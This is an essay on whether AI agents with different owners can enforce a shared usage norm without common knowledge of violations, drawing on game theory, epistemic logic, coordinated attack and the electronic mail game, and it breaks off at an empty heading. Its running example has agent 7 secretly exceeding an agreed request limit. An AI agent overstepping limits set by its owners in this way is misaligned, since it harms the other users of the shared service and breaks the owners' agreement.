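# Can AI agents enforce norms without common knowledge of violations?

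## Norms, sanctions and who sees a violation

In decentralized enforcement, a group's members uphold its rules themselves, detecting violations and deciding on penalties without a police force, court or administrator. Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011) lists medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe among the classic human cases where this apparently worked. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on an owner's behalf) face the same enforcement problem when they belong to different owners and share a resource that any of them can overuse.

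Suppose ten agents, each with a different owner, use one data service that can answer 1,000 requests a minute. The owners have agreed to limit each agent to 100 requests a minute. The agents also swap stored answers, which reduces the number of requests they need to send. Then agent 7 starts sending 300 requests a minute. The service slows down for everyone, but seven of the other agents attribute the slowdown to ordinary traffic. Only agents 2 and 5 notice that the extra load comes from agent 7.

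The other agents can stop swapping answers with agent 7. Suppose agent 7 gains 5 units a round from its extra requests and loses 1 unit for each agent that refuses to swap with it. If two agents refuse, it is still 3 units ahead and has no reason to stop, but if six refuse, it is 1 unit behind. Each refuser also loses 1 unit in missed swaps, and gets 2 units back in faster service only if agent 7 returns to its limit.

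The limit of 100 requests is a norm, a rule of behaviour that a group's members back with sanctions. A sanction is a penalty that one or more agents impose on another for breaking a norm. It can be a fine or an expulsion, but Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, give milder examples, such as withdrawn cooperation and damage to reputation. A joint sanction works only if a minimum number of agents take part, in this case six. Decentralized enforcement does not have to be joint, and Hadfield and Weingast also include a single trader who retaliates after being wronged.

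### Repeated games and patience

Refusals matter to Agent 7 because it will meet the same agents again. This makes the interaction a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choices every round and each can base its next move on what it has seen so far. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only its own.

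The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) interprets as a partnership. If both partners work, each gets 2. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gets 3 and the worker loses 1. If both shirk, both get 0. Both shirking is the only equilibrium when the game is played once, but there can be others when it is repeated forever. Suppose each partner works until someone shirks, and then shirks forever. Shirking now earns 3 and nothing afterwards, while working earns 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). Working earns more whenever δ is above 1/3, but shirking forever remains an equilibrium at any δ. Similarly, it is an equilibrium among the ten agents for nobody ever to refuse to deal with agent 7, since an agent that refuses alone only loses. Patience alone therefore does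 not determine whether a group enforces its norm.

Hadfield and Weingast use a small model to show why a sanction may have to be joint. One seller serves two buyers, who pay in advance, and the seller can cheat either of them by skipping the cost of proper delivery. If the price is 10, delivery costs 5 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, cheating one buyer saves the seller 5 today. If one buyer boycotts the next round, the seller loses a profit of 5, worth 4.5 today, which is too little to deter cheating. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth 9 today, which is enough. In general, with price P and delivery cost c, one boycotter is too few and two are enough when c lies between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

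Delay also makes overuse harder to deter among the ten agents. If the refusals come one round after agent 7's overuse, six of them cause a discounted loss of 5.4 at δ = 0.9, which is still more than the 5 it gained. At δ = 0.8 the loss is only 4.8, so a seventh refusal is needed.

### What the agents can see

This arithmetic assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every agent sees what every other agent did. The ten agents would have it if the data service published an exact count of each agent's requests every minute. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same signal of past behaviour, but the signal may be wrong. For example, a shared status page might sometimes attribute one agent's requests to another. Under private monitoring, each agent sees only its own signal. Agents 2 and 5 are in this position because they have only their own timing measurements, and so are the seven agents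 whose measurements showed nothing odd.

Even an accurate observation is unverifiable if the observer cannot prove it to anyone else. Agent 2 may have measured agent 7's traffic perfectly, but its log is a text file that it could have forged, and agent 4 cannot tell whether it did. If the service gave agent 2 a signed receipt of agent 7's traffic, the evidence would still be private, because only agent 2 would hold it, but agent 2 could prove its observation to anyone it chose.

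Public signals are useful even when they are wrong, because players can coordinate on them. As Mailath and Morris explain, players under public monitoring share a history and can base later moves on it. If the status page shows agent 7 above its limit, everybody can refuse in the next round and expect the others to do the same. Private monitoring gives them no shared history. In a widely used example, each partner independently misreads the other's action with a small probability ε. One partner may then start to punish while the other believes all is well.

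### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Here an agent, whether a program or a person, knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between mutual and common knowledge with a class of students who each know that the instructor will be late. Each may think that only she knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

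Agents 2 and 5 are like the students before anyone speaks. Consider only these two, and four possible situations:

- agent 7 overuses the service and both notice;
- agent 7 overuses it and only agent 2 notices;
- agent 7 overuses it and only agent 5 notices;
- agent 7 keeps to its limit and there is nothing to notice.

Suppose agents 2 and 5 have both noticed that agent 7 exceeded its limit. Agent 2 can't rule out that agent 5 missed the overuse and so thinks agent 7 may have kept to its limit. The overuse is therefore mutual knowledge between agents 2 and 5, but not common knowledge.

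In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) turned this kind of chain into a mathematical definition of common knowledge. The chain starts from the actual situation, and each step leads to a situation that some agent cannot tell apart from the previous one. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach. In Aumann's example, two people gain common knowledge of an event by both being present when it happens and seeing each other there.

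The term is a few years older. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in the book *Convention* (1969), to explain how people come to rely on one another's following a convention. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, stresses that Lewis built the concept on reasons to believe, and not on knowledge. Lewis asks for some state of affairs, such as an announcement in a full room, that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that it holds; it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this; and it indicates to everyone the fact in question. If the members also have reason to think that they share background information and standards of inference, all the higher levels follow, and nobody has to think them through one by one. (Ten agents that run on different models might not meet that last condition.)

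Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because a belief that arises in this way may be false. If the status page wrongly shows agent 7 above its limit, the reading is common knowledge, and all ten agents have a common reason to believe in a violation that never happened. Agents who rely on a fallible public signal have common knowledge of the signal, but not of the violation in Aumann's sense.

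### The norm, the violation and the sanction

A group can have common knowledge of a norm without having common knowledge of a violation or the sanction for it. In the shared-service case, the norm may well be common knowledge, for example if the owners set the limit in a joint meeting and all ten agents hold the minutes and a list of who else received them. The violation is not common knowledge, because only agents 2 and 5 have noticed it. The sanction is not common knowledge either if the owners never settled what should follow a breach. No agent can then tell whether the others would refuse to swap answers, when they would start or how long they would continue.

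People can also see the same act and disagree about whether it is a violation. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, everyone sees every delivery, but the buyers have no shared view of which deliveries are wrongful, since each judges by private standards that the others cannot reproduce. Their remedy is an institution, anything from village elders to a supreme court, that gives one answer per case and whose classifications everyone can consult. The ten agents would have the same problem if an exact public count showed 300 requests from agent 7, of which 200 were automatic retries after errors, and the owners had never decided whether retries count. Even agents that all read the same count and consider it a breach may not act if some expect an immediate boycott and others expect a warning first.

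### The sceptical argument

The case against enforcement in groups like this one has five premises.

1. A sanction deters only if several agents carry it out.
2. An agent that sanctions alone loses by it.
3. So each agent sanctions only if it is sure enough that others will.
4. That assurance requires common knowledge of the violation.
5. Private or noisy observation never yields common knowledge.

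The conclusion is that where agents observe one another privately or with errors, enforcement fails, and the norm fails with it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and a model by the political scientist Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a good reason to take that premise seriously. Four people each want to join a revolt if at least three people in total take part. Each knows how willing her neighbours in a network are, but nothing about the others. If the network is a square, each person has two neighbours, so everyone knows of three willing people, including herself, yet nobody revolts. Person 1 does not know whether person 3, in the opposite corner, is willing. If person 3 were not, person 2 would know of only two willing people and would stay at home, so person 1 cannot count on person 2. If the network instead links three of the four to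 one another, those three have common knowledge that they are willing, and they can revolt. The same reasoning seems to apply to agents deciding whether to refuse to deal with agent 7.

Still, critics can contest every premise. Premise 1 holds in the shared-service case because of that case's particular numbers. In the two-person partnership, a single punisher is enough, and an agent that was agent 7's only source of some vital data could deter it alone.

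Premise 2 leaves out what a sanctioner may gain later. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the buyer who starts the boycott gives up two rounds of trade, boycotting alone in the first, hoping that the other buyer will join and the cheating will end for good. In other models, anyone who fails to punish a violation can be punished too. Hadfield and Weingast set those models aside, partly because it is hard to explain, from outside the equilibrium, why anyone would adopt such a strategy.

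Few would deny premise 3, but "sure enough" may mean much less than certain. If an agent loses 1 by refusing and gains 2 if its refusal is decisive, refusing is worthwhile once it sees a better than even chance of being decisive. An agent that expects six others to refuse anyway would therefore rather leave it to them, and common knowledge does not remove that incentive.

Premise 4 has drawn several objections. Some theorists replace it with a weaker condition, common p-belief, which requires only sufficiently high probabilities at every level of belief about others' beliefs. Kandori (2001) attributed the difficulty of repeated games with private monitoring to the players' lack of common information, but also reported that recent work had found cooperation possible in some of these games.

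The philosopher Harvey Lederman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, goes much further. Suppose Alice and Bob look at a mast 300 cm tall. Eyesight is approximate, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down past 100 cm. Alice and Bob therefore lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm, though both can plainly see it. If Lederman is right, premise 5 is true of all observation, however public. Premise 4 would then have to be false, because people coordinate all the time, and Lederman does conclude that coordination doesn't require common knowledge. Daniel Immerman replies that this chain of reasoning often breaks, for instance when both observers know that there are no masts between 100 and 300 cm.

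Premise 5 does not distinguish between noisy public signals and private observation. A noisy public signal gives the agents common knowledge of the signal's reading, but not of the violation. Whether they can act on the reading alone is a dispute about premise 4. The sceptic has a stronger case with private observation. Agents 2 and 5 could tell each other and the other agents what they saw, but if any message may get lost, no number of messages and confirmations will produce common knowledge. Computer scientists know this result from the coordinated attack problem.

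## Why unreliable messages do not produce common knowledge

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on separate hills above an enemy. They win if both attack at the same moment, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) credits Jim Gray with formalizing the problem in 1978 and describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

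Enforcement runs into the same problem when two agents have to apply a sanction at the same moment. Suppose agents 2 and 5 each hold one of two keys to agent 7's account on the data service. If both withdraw their keys at once, agent 7 loses access, but if only one does, agent 7 notices, restores its access and cuts off that agent. Agents 2 and 5 talk over a network that may lose any message, and neither will withdraw its key unless it is sure the other will too.

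Agent 2 writes "withdraw at midnight" to agent 5. Agent 2 can't tell whether the message arrived, and agent 5 won't act without it, so agent 2 waits for a confirmation. Agent 5 sends one but can't tell whether it arrived, and it knows that agent 2 won't act without it. If agent 2 confirms the confirmation, agent 2 can't tell whether that message arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough. They assume that each agent follows a fixed rule, that neither acts if no message gets through, and that the rules never let one act without the other. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time the agents act:

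1. If no message has arrived, neither agent acts, by assumption.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough, but that k + 1 are. Whoever sent the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived, and so would act even if it had gone missing.
3. Since the two always act together, the intended receiver would also act without the last message. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

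So agents 2 and 5 never expel agent 7, even on a night when the network delivers everything.

Common knowledge comes in because the rules never let an agent act alone. An agent that withdraws its key therefore knows that the other is doing the same, and knows that the other knows this, and so on. Whenever the two act, it is common knowledge that they are acting. But each message that arrives adds only one level of knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove the general result that, where the network may lose any message, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so with no messages at all. (Agents that share a clock still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.)

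No finite number of levels of "everyone knows" is enough to guarantee a simultaneous attack, but some joint tasks need only a finite number. In the muddy children puzzle, k children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but her own. Their father repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that she is muddy. The muddy children can do so at the k-th question if they start with k levels of "everyone knows" that at least one child is muddy, but k − 1 levels are too few.

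Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee that if one agent withdraws its key, the other will eventually do the same, even if they need not act simultaneously. They add that it is easy to write a protocol under which the other agent will very probably follow, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through.

### Delay without loss

A group can fail to reach common knowledge even when every message arrives. If a fact is common knowledge among its members, every member knows that it is, and no member can know this before it is true. So when a fact becomes common knowledge, every member's information has to change at the same moment.

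Halpern and Moses illustrate the difficulty with two processors and a message that takes either no time or exactly ε seconds to arrive. Suppose ε is one second and agent 2 sends agent 5 an undated message at noon. By 12:00:01, agent 2 is sure that agent 5 has it. But agent 5 does not know when it was sent. If it arrived at 12:00:01, agent 5 must allow that it may have been sent at that moment, in which case agent 2 would not be sure of its arrival until 12:00:02. Agent 2 therefore has to wait until 12:00:02 to know that agent 5 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 5 has the message. Each further level takes another second, so the agents never reach all the levels that common knowledge requires.

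Either of two changes would solve the problem. If it were common knowledge that messages take exactly one second, the message would be common knowledge at 12:00:01. The same would be true if the delay still varied up to one second but the agents shared a synchronized clock and agent 2 wrote the sending time into the message. In both cases, the two agents' knowledge changes at the same moment.

Real systems have neither perfectly synchronized clocks nor perfectly known message delays, and Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact can become common knowledge under these conditions. The result also applies to people, since listeners don't all take in a public announcement at exactly the same instant. Strictly speaking, then, it never becomes common knowledge among them. Like Lederman's argument about the mast, this suggests that everyday coordination needs only something weaker than common knowledge.

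### Weaker states and what they support

Halpern and Moses define the weaker states by changing one part of the definition of common knowledge. Common knowledge of a fact φ is the weakest state X that satisfies

X = everyone knows (φ and X).

Replacing "everyone knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "everyone comes to know within an interval of ε" gives ε-common knowledge. Replacing it with "everyone knows when their own clock reads T" gives timestamped common knowledge, and replacing it with "everyone knows at some time" gives eventual common knowledge.

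| State | Conditions that can produce it | Coordination it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | A known exact delay, or a shared clock, dated messages and a maximum delay | Everyone acts at the same moment |
| ε-common knowledge | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of one another | Everyone acts within ε of one another |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Clocks that differ by a limited amount, a maximum delay, and a message that names the time T | Each agent acts when its own clock reads T |
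| Eventual common knowledge | Certain delivery with no limit on the delay | Everyone acts sooner or later |

Most joint sanctions do not need to be simultaneous. A boycott harms agent 7 nearly as much if the six refusals begin within two seconds of one another as if they begin together, so ε-common knowledge would be enough. Eventual common knowledge is less useful, because a sanction with no deadline may come too late to deter a violator that discounts the future.

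Agents cannot produce any of these states by sending messages that may be lost. Halpern and Moses prove that if ε-common or eventual common knowledge of a fact would not arise without any messages, it does not arise however many messages get through. The same is true of timestamped common knowledge if every clock eventually reads T, because it then implies eventual common knowledge. If messages always arrive but may take arbitrarily long, agents can use them to reach eventual common knowledge of what a message reports, but not ε-common knowledge.

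### The electronic mail game

The generals insist on certainty, but most agents would act if success were likely enough. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that even players who only maximize their expected payoff can fail to coordinate, however many messages they exchange. The version below uses the numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with agents 2 and 5 as the players.

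Agent 7 has kept to its limit with probability 0.51 and overused the service with probability 0.49. Only agent 2 can see which it did. Agents 2 and 5 then each decide whether to keep dealing with agent 7 or to refuse.

- If agent 7 has kept to its limit, an agent that refuses loses 4. An agent that keeps dealing gets 2 if the other does too, and otherwise 0.
- If agent 7 has overused the service, an agent that keeps dealing gets 0. Two agents that both refuse get 2 each, but an agent that refuses alone loses 4.

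When agent 2 sees overuse, its mail program automatically sends agent 5 a message. Each agent's program then confirms every message it receives. The network loses each message with probability ε, here 0.1, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each agent sees only how many messages its own program has sent.

1. Suppose agent 2 has seen no overuse. Refusing would cost it 4, so it keeps dealing.
2. Suppose agent 5 has received nothing. Either there was no overuse (probability 0.51), or there was and the first message went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The chance that there was no overuse is 0.51/0.559, or about 0.91. Agent 5 expects about 1.8 from dealing and at best −3.5 from refusing, so it keeps dealing.
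3. Suppose agent 2 has seen the overuse and sent one message, but has had no confirmation. Either the message went missing (0.1), or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that agent 5 has received nothing is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case agent 5 keeps dealing, by step 2. Refusing is therefore worth at most −4 × 0.53 + 2 × 0.47, or about −1.2, while dealing is worth 0. Agent 2 keeps dealing.
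4. Suppose agent 5 has received one message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. It now knows about the overuse. But the chance that its confirmation went missing is again about 0.53, and in that case agent 2 keeps dealing, by step 3. So agent 5 keeps dealing too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. An agent that has heard nothing since its last message assigns probability ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε) to that message having been lost. This is more than one half for every positive ε, so the expected payoff from refusing is always less than −1. If the network lost only one message in a thousand, about a thousand would get through on average, and both agents would still keep dealing with agent 7. If the overuse were common knowledge, both agents refusing would be an equilibrium, and each would receive 2.

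Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. The result holds only if an agent loses at least about as much by refusing alone as it gains by refusing together with the other. If a lone refuser lost only 1, there would be an equilibrium in which agent 2 refuses as soon as it sees the overuse and agent 5 refuses as soon as it hears of it. Agent 2 would then expect about 0.4 from refusing in step 3. The shared-service case from the previous section narrowly meets the condition for the result, because a refuser loses 1 if the boycott fails and nets 1 if it works. If two refusals were enough in that case, refusing in step 3 would be worth about −0.05.

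Suppose someone switches off the automatic confirmations, so that agent 2 sends one message and expects no reply. Agent 2 assigns a probability of 0.9 to agent 5 having received it, so its expected payoff from refusing is −4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.4 if agent 5 refuses whenever the message arrives. It is an equilibrium for both agents to refuse in this way, and the joint sanction works nine times out of ten. The agents therefore do better with one message than with a thousand, because without confirmations agent 2 doesn't have to worry about a missing reply.

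It is less clear whether agents would choose to omit the confirmations. *Faulty Communication*, a paper in *Frontiers of Theoretical Economics*, finds that Rubinstein's negative result may still hold when the players decide whether to communicate. The result does hold with more realistic message timing, and it extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together.

### Common knowledge tied to events

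In the mail game, the agents fail to coordinate. But when agents are sure that a message will arrive and only its timing is uncertain, they can often act on it without trouble, even though it never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, take this as a sign that the usual definition of common knowledge is wrong for situations in which knowledge changes over time. They point out that, under that definition, variations in internet delay prevent anything said in an online meeting from becoming common knowledge.

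They replace "everyone knows now" with what each agent knows when a particular event happens to it. When agent 2 sends the message, it knows that agent 5, on receiving it, will know that agent 2 knew this when sending it, and so on without end. The two events can be hours apart. In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note. If pigeons always arrive, the note's contents are common knowledge between the sender when she releases the bird and the receiver when it lands.

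The events must satisfy a condition that Gonczarowski and Moses call co-occurrence. In every possible history, either all of the events happen, perhaps at different times, or none of them does. They prove that co-occurrence is both necessary and sufficient for a message's contents to become common knowledge in their sense. A delay of unknown length does not affect co-occurrence, but a possible loss destroys it, since there is then a history in which agent 2 sends the message and agent 5 never receives it. Gonczarowski and Moses don't consider this a defect. In the mail game the benefits of common knowledge disappear too, so in their view no concept that applies there deserves the name. (They note that Friedenberg and Halpern's "action-stamped common belief", from 2023, does apply there. It concerns what each agent believes if and when it acts.)

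The new definition also predicts behaviour. In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive within one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense does not arise before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Yet it is an equilibrium for the first general to prepare when he sends the emissary and for the second to prepare when the emissary arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses extend this to a family of two-player attack games in which a failed attack has an infinitely negative payoff. Whatever the pattern of delays, the players can gain from an equilibrium only if they can reach common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both will be ready in time.

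Premise 5 of the sceptical argument, that private observation never yields common knowledge, is therefore too strong. If agent 2 alone sees the overuse and reports it over a network that always delivers, agents 2 and 5 can have all the common knowledge that a joint sanction needs, provided agent 2 would never send the report unless the overuse had happened. If agent 2 might send a false report, only the accusation is common knowledge. The premise holds if the network may lose the report.

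### Randomized protocols

Agents that follow a protocol can make disagreement rare even on a network that loses messages. In randomized coordinated attack, which Varghese and Lynch introduced in 1996, the agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then each decides yes or no on the expulsion. If any agent starts out against it, all must decide no. If all start out in favour and every message arrives, all must decide yes. In every other case they may decide either way, but the chance that they disagree must stay below a set limit.

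In Varghese and Lynch's algorithm, one agent draws a random number k from 1 to R and attaches it to its messages. Every agent passes on everything it has learned and keeps track of its "information level". An agent starts at level 0, reaches level 1 once it has heard from every other agent, directly or through others, and reaches level n + 1 once it knows that all the others have reached level n. At the end, an agent decides yes if it knows k, knows that everyone started in favour, and has reached level k. The agents can disagree only if one has reached exactly level k and another has stopped at k − 1. Since k is random, this happens with probability at most 1/R.

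Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that these levels correspond to levels of knowledge. An agent at level 1 knows how all the agents started out. An agent at level 2 knows that everyone knows this, and each further level adds another "everyone knows". They also prove that no algorithm can do better than 1/R, closing the small gap left by the earlier lower bound of 1/(R + 1).

The proof follows a chain of possible runs in which all the agents start out in favour. At one end of the chain, no messages arrive, so an agent can't rule out that another started out against and has to decide no. At the other end, every message arrives and the agent has to decide yes. Neighbouring runs look the same to one of two agents, so that agent has the same chance of deciding yes in both. In each run, the other agent's chance of deciding yes can differ from the first one's by at most the permitted chance of disagreement.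 The chance of a yes therefore has to climb from 0 to 1 in R steps of at most that size, so the permitted chance of disagreement must be at least 1/R.

With ten rounds, the agents may disagree one time in ten, and they need a hundred rounds to reduce this to one in a hundred. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who destroys messages, as long as he chooses which ones in advance and cannot read them. Agent 7 might be such an opponent if it controlled part of the network. A slightly more reliable network could make disagreement much rarer. If at least one message gets through in every round, the lower bound on the chance of disagreement falls to a constant times 3<sup>−R</sup>, although Varghese and Lynch's algorithm may not come close to it.

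More messages help these agents, but not the players in the mail game, because the agents follow the algorithm whether or not it benefits them. An owner can program an agent to do this, but ten owners with separate interests may not all choose to.

### What databases and shared ledgers attain

Engineers have built systems without strict common knowledge for decades. The sites of a distributed database usually record a transaction at slightly different times, and Halpern and Moses describe a short "window of vulnerability" in which the sites hold inconsistent histories. The histories agree again once all the sites have recorded the transaction. Halpern and Moses also say that agents can reason as if they had common knowledge, provided no agent will ever observe anything that contradicts that assumption. But an agent that has to act during the window may find that the others are not yet acting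 with it.

A blockchain gives agents with no central authority a shared record of this kind. It is a ledger, or list of transactions, of which each participant keeps its own copy, and the copies may differ near the end. Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, worked out what the participants know about one another's copies. They consider two properties, both of which concern honest agents, meaning those that have followed the protocol since they joined:

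- **T-consistency:** if one honest agent's copy contains an entry with at least T later entries after it, every honest agent's copy will keep everything up to that entry in the same order from then on.
- **Δ-weak growth:** if one honest agent's copy has N entries, every honest agent's copy will have at least N entries within a time Δ.

The agents' copies must grow as well as be consistent. Suppose agent 2's copy shows a record of agent 7's overuse with T entries after it. Agent 5's copy may have the same record near its end, and if that copy never grew, agent 5 would never learn that the record was settled. With both consistency and growth, agent 2 knows that within Δ every honest agent will see the record as settled and will know the same about the others. Halpern and Pass prove that the two properties together are equivalent to a form of common knowledge with delay. Within Δ, all honest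 agents know, and go on knowing, that within Δ all honest agents will know, and so on. "Go on knowing" covers agents that join later.

They apply this to a contract that two players want to sign only after some event appears on the ledger. A player who signs alone suffers an infinite loss. If the deadline is at least 2Δ after the event first counts as settled on a judge's copy, it is an equilibrium for each player to sign as soon as the event is settled on her own copy. The ten agents could time a boycott in the same way, each refusing to deal with agent 7 once the record is settled on its own copy. All the honest agents would then start within Δ of one another. The ten agents would also need a guarantee that an honest agent's report reaches the ledger in reasonable time, which neither of the two properties provides.

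No known blockchain protocol guaranteed both properties when Halpern and Pass wrote. Nakamoto's protocol, which underlies Bitcoin, provides them only with high probability, and only if most participants are honest and the difficulty of adding entries is set appropriately for the network's longest delay. A ledger also spreads false entries as reliably as true ones, so the honest agents would still need another way to check whether agent 2's accusation was true.

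## How much shared belief a joint sanction needs

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument holds that an agent sanctions only if it is sure enough that others will. How sure it has to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose again that agents 2 and 5 hold the two keys to agent 7's account and can expel agent 7 only if both withdraw them. An agent that joins a successful sanction ends up better off by b than if it had stood by. If the sanction fails, the agent ends up worse off by c. An agent that gives success a probability q therefore expects joining to be worth qb − (1 − q)c more than standing by. This is at least zero when

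q ≥ c/(b + c).

With b = 2 and c = 3, an agent joins if it thinks the sanction has at least a 60% chance of success. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) derives the same condition for two generals who each gain 1 from a victory and lose M in a failed attack. Each general attacks if he thinks the probability that the other will attack is at least M/(M + 1), which is 90% when M is 9.

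So premise 3 is true, but a group can make it less demanding. If the other agents refunded half of what a lone sanctioner loses, c would fall from 3 to 1.5 and the threshold from 60% to 43%.

The gain b is how much better off an agent is as a participant than as a bystander. When both keys are necessary, an agent that stands by prevents the expulsion, so b is the whole benefit of the sanction. But in the boycott, b is at best zero for an agent that expects six others to refuse anyway. The threshold is then c/c, or 100%, and the agent has no reason to join even if it is certain the boycott will succeed. To prevent this free-riding, the group would have to give participants something that bystanders do not get, such as a share of a fine. In the rest of this section, b is positive.

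### Common p-belief

To estimate q, agent 2 has to predict what agent 5 will do, and agent 5 has to predict what agent 2 will do. The agents therefore need beliefs about each other's beliefs again, but with probabilities instead of certainty. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to that being the case, and so on at every further level.

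We can test for common p-belief without checking each level of belief in turn. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, call an event p-evident if everyone gives it probability at least p whenever it happens. In the electronic mail game without confirmations, agent 2's single report of the overuse arrives with probability 0.9. The event "agent 2 sent the message and it arrived" is 0.9-evident, because when it happens agent 5 is certain of it and agent 2 gives it probability 0.9. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proved that a fact is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event has happened and everyone gives the fact probability at least p whenever that event happens. So if the message arrives, the overuse is common 0.9-belief. With automatic confirmations switched on, the overuse never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half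 or more.

Monderer and Samet also showed that common p-belief can support equilibrium play in games with a finite number of actions. If a set of actions would be a strict equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs, meaning that anyone who deviated alone would lose by it, then there is some p below 1 such that the players can still take those actions in equilibrium whenever the payoffs are common p-belief.

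For a sanction that each agent either joins or does not, p is the threshold c/(b + c). In the lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, Oyama (2015) proves this for agents that never sanction without grounds. A plan to sanction in certain situations is an equilibrium exactly when those situations form a p-evident event. The most the agents can achieve is to sanction whenever it is common p-belief that they have grounds.

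Premise 4 is therefore false as stated. Self-interested agents need common p-belief, and they need common knowledge only in the limiting case where the loss from a failed sanction is infinitely larger than the gain from a successful one.

### Two observers

Suppose agents 2 and 5 each have a detector that watches agent 7, who breaks the limit in 10% of rounds. In a round without a violation, each detector raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. The detectors err independently. An agent withdraws its key only if its detector raises an alarm. If both agents withdraw, each gains 2, whether or not agent 7 was guilty, and an agent that withdraws alone loses 3. An agent therefore expects to gain from withdrawing only if it believes the other will withdraw with probability above the threshold of 0.6.

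In the first case, each detector catches 90% of violations. In 10,000 rounds there are 1,000 violations. Agent 2's detector sounds in 900 of these and in 450 of the other 9,000 rounds, for 1,350 alarms in total. Agent 5's detector also sounds in 810 of those 900 rounds and in 22.5 of those 450. When agent 2's alarm sounds, it therefore assigns a probability of 832.5/1,350, or about 0.62, to agent 5's alarm having sounded too. That is just above the threshold, so it is an equilibrium for each agent to withdraw its key when its alarm sounds.

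If each detector catches only 80% of violations, agent 2 gets 800 + 450 = 1,250 alarms, and agent 5 also gets an alarm in 640 + 22.5 = 662.5 of those cases. The probability that agent 5 shares agent 2's alarm falls to 0.53, and withdrawing is worth 2 × 0.53 − 3 × 0.47, or about −0.35. Neither agent withdraws its key, so agent 7 can break the limit without losing access. An alarmed agent still puts the probability of a violation at 800/1,250, or 0.64. When both alarms sound, each agent therefore believes in the violation with more than the required 0.6 probability. But the violation is not common 0.6-belief, because each agent gives only a 0.53 probability to the other having been alarmed.

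The owners could get around this by programming their agents to withdraw on every alarm. The two agents would then expel agent 7 after 64% of its violations, and each would lose an average of 0.35 per alarm. As Morris and Shin point out, agents that pursue their own interests need common p-belief, but agents that reliably follow rules can do without it.

In the final case, one public alarm replaces the two private detectors. It also catches 80% of violations and has the same rate of false alarms. It sounds 1,250 times, and each time both agents hear it and know that the other does. Both withdraw their keys every time, although agent 7 is guilty in only 64% of those cases.

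| Detectors | Chance that the other agent is alarmed too | Joint sanctions after a violation, per 10,000 rounds | Joint sanctions without a violation, per 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, catching 90% | 0.62 | 810 | about 23 |
| Private, catching 80% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Public, catching 80% | 1 | 800 | 450 |

With the public alarm, the agents punish nearly as many violations as they do with the better private detectors, but twenty times as many innocent rounds. The alarm would still coordinate them if each lost 3, instead of gaining 2, by expelling an innocent agent 7. Withdrawing would then be worth 2 × 0.64 − 3 × 0.36 = 0.2. With the 90% private detectors, it would be worth exactly 0.

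Private detectors also work less well as violations become rarer. If the threat of expulsion led agent 7 to break the limit in only 5% of rounds, more alarms would be false, and false alarms rarely coincide. Even with the 90% detectors, an alarmed agent would then expect the other to be alarmed with probability 0.46, and the sanction would collapse. In this example, the two agents cannot keep violations below about 9% of rounds. A public alarm has no such minimum if the agents also gain from wrongful expulsions, but at a violation rate of 5% it would be wrong more often than right.

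### Agreement against accuracy

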